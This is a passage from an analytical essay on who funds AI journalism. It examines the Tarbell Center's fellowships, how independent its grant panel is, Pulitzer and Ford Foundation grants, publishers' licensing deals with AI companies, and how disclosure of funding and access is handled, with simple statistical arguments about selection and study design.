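amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, a piece from a partisan newsletter that favours the industry, calls this kind of influence "selection power" and distinguishes it from editorial control. A patron who never tells painters what to paint can still fill a gallery with one style by choosing the painters. Applicants for Tarbell's grants have to describe what they have written and what they plan to write, so the centre knows a good deal about their opinions before it pays them. The newsletter is also indignant that the grants work out at about $7,600 per article. That is about six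 and a half weeks' pay for a fellow on $60,000, which is not much for an investigation.

The argument about selection is sound, and the firewall doesn't answer it, because the firewall begins to work only after the centre has chosen somebody. The newsletter's evidence is much weaker. Its author applied for a grant and wrote in advance that a refusal would prove the centre was buying a viewpoint. In amuse on X's *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, a later attack on coverage of Nvidia's chief executive, the author reports that the centre refused, and that it also turned down every journalist the author knew who was favourable or neutral towards AI. But most grant schemes refuse most people. Suppose that one application in ten succeeds and that five of these journalists applied. The chance that all five would fail, even if the centre ignored their opinions entirely,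 is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

so this would happen more often than not.

The people who choose the grantees are a more serious concern. Creative Writing News names five members of what it calls an independent panel that assesses applications for reporting grants. Three of them have ties to the centre through their own publications. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer. Timothy B. Lee edits the newsletter Understanding AI, where the centre used to pay a reporter. Casey Newton had worked with the centre through his newsletter, Platformer, and now has the grant for *Machine Gods*. "Independent" is the wrong word for a panel on which these three are a majority of the named members, although Newton's grant came from a different fund and all three are experienced journalists who may choose well.

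According to amuse on X, the centre had 24 working fellows after its September 2026 intake. If the centre's estimate of a few dozen full-time AI reporters is roughly right, its fellows are a substantial share of the people who cover the subject. That would give one foundation a good deal of influence over who enters the profession, even if every fellow is honest.

Some evidence points the other way. In a comment on Manifund, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs an AI safety research organisation, says that Tarbell's journalists usually read the paper before they call, make far fewer factual errors than most reporters he deals with, and ask critical questions. He isn't neutral, because he is a donor and they interview him, but an outsider could count the factual errors. Transformer has also criticised people close to its own funders. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*,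 it accused Public First Action, a campaign group that had received $20 million from Anthropic, of hiding the source of at least $5.5 million in election money. Transformer objected to the group's methods but not its aims, so the article is better evidence of honesty than of a wide range of opinion.

Some critics go further and treat the centre as a front for Anthropic. One of them, amuse on X, says that the centre's rules bar gifts from frontier companies but not from people who own shares in them, and that both Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Those investments are a financial interest, and a story about Anthropic by a Tarbell fellow should mention them. But they don't explain the donors' motives well, since Tallinn was funding work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed.

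### A funder that prefers other stories

The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism around the world, trains reporters and gives grants with a different emphasis. It wants stories about how AI systems "are designed, sold and deployed in communities", with attention to the people they affect directly, according to a summary of the scheme, *AI Reporting Grants*, on a website for effective altruists.

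The Ford Foundation gave the Pulitzer Center $525,000 between 2024 and 2026 to train 1,000 journalists, with the stated aim that policymakers would hear about "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". That is $525 per journalist. A short course will influence many reporters slightly, while a Tarbell fellowship, which costs more than a hundred times as much per person, pays a year's salary and can start a career.

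The Ford Foundation, like Coefficient Giving, has a side in the dispute over priorities. A reporter with Pulitzer money could find it easier to pursue a story about a wrongful arrest than one about a worrying laboratory result. Anyone who distrusts a story about superintelligence because Coefficient Giving funded it should be equally suspicious of a story about biased software that Ford helped to pay for. It would be more sensible to check both stories, and it is good that the two funders disagree.

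### Money from the companies

AI companies pay for journalism too. OpenAI has supported the American Journalism Project, which funds local news, and AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute. The project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* says that philanthropy must protect editorial independence, "both real and perceived", but the project accepts money from companies. Much of this support helps newsrooms use AI, so a local paper may come to rely on tools from a company it should be investigating.

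Publishers get larger sums from licensing their articles to AI companies. These companies trained their models on news articles, mostly without asking. In WUWM's *Why some journalists are adding AI to their toolkit*, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, says that publishers who charge for their work would see this as theft. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers sold OpenAI the right to use their articles, including News Corp (which owns *The Wall Street Journal*), Vox Media and *Time* in 2024.

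Licensing work to AI companies and suing them both give a publisher a stake in how people see those companies. A publisher with a licence wants its customer to prosper and renew, while one that is suing benefits if the public thinks the companies stole from it. Some outlets have conflicting interests. At both *Time* and *The Verge*, the company has received money from OpenAI and the newsroom has had Tarbell fellows.

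The *Journal*'s coverage was already more favourable than that of the *Times* and *The Washington Post* in 2021 and 2022, before there was a licence or a lawsuit, so comparing the *Journal* with the *Times* today can't show whether either affected coverage. A proper study would measure how much each paper's coverage changed after the deal and compare that with the change at a similar paper that signed nothing. If favourable coverage rose by 7 points at the paper with the deal and 5 at the other, the deal could account for at most about 2 points, because something else was affecting both papers.

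Such a study also needs far more articles than most content analyses use. Suppose that roughly 60 per cent of articles are favourable and that researchers read 100 from each paper before the deal and 100 after it. The standard error of the final comparison is

√(4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.098

or nearly 10 points, which gives a margin of error of about 19 points either way. To get the margin down to 5 points, they would need around 1,500 articles from each paper in each period. A small study that finds "no effect" of a licence therefore leaves room for quite a large one. A large study would still have to allow for the chance that publishers who already liked AI were quicker to sign.

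Companies can also support reporting by giving journalists early access to information, which costs them almost nothing. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI sent draft figures to the press so that reporters on its list could have a story ready. Reporters who expect to be on the list next time have some reason to soften their criticism. Company sources already dominate AI news, and newsrooms with little money have the greatest need for ready-made stories. Critics of the Tarbell Center worry about journalism that is free to the newsroom hosting it, but much of what companies offer reporters is also free.

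### What readers are told

The centre's safeguards depend on the newsrooms, and accounts differ on whether newsrooms must disclose its support. Abu-Fadel reports that the centre asks them to. According to amuse on X, Crosson told Fox News that host newsrooms must do so on the reporter's author page. Most readers would miss a disclosure there because few ever open an author page.

The Center for Investigative Reporting's *Editorial Standards and Practices* sets a better rule by requiring disclosure of any reasonably perceived conflict of interest in the story itself. NBC could have done this in one sentence: "The Tarbell Center, which pays this reporter's salary, receives money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in this story." The *Times* and Vox Media usually print a similar line about their dealings with OpenAI. Hardly any outlets disclose access this way, though "OpenAI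 gave reporters these figures before the launch" is just as short. Abu-Fadel's own article is unusually open about how it was written, with a note at the end explaining that an AI drafted it and human editors revised it.

In *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, Lee told Understanding AI's subscribers that the Tarbell Center had paid the reporter Kai Williams until that week, and that their subscriptions would pay him from then on.

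Disclosing a reporter's funding doesn't cover the people the reporter quotes. amuse on X points out that two Tarbell fellows at different newspapers quoted the same expert, from the Foundation for American Innovation, which lists Coefficient Giving among its own supporters. Readers of both papers might have thought the two reporters and the expert had reached their judgements separately. This doesn't make the expert wrong, but adding a source with no ties to that funder would help readers more than another disclosure.

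Shared funding makes influence possible. Showing that it happened would require a donor's message about a story, an editor's account of an article dropped because of the funding, or a measurable change in what reporters write. Researchers could look for such a change among the Tarbell fellows by comparing their articles with those of colleagues on the same beat in the same newsroom, and with what the fellows wrote before they applied. A change after the funding began would suggest pressure, while a difference that was already there would suggest that the fellowship selected reporters who wrote that way.

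The centre could itself settle much of the argument about selection. It has every application it has refused, and it could let an outside researcher remove the names, sort all the proposals by their attitude to AI, and publish how many of each kind succeeded.
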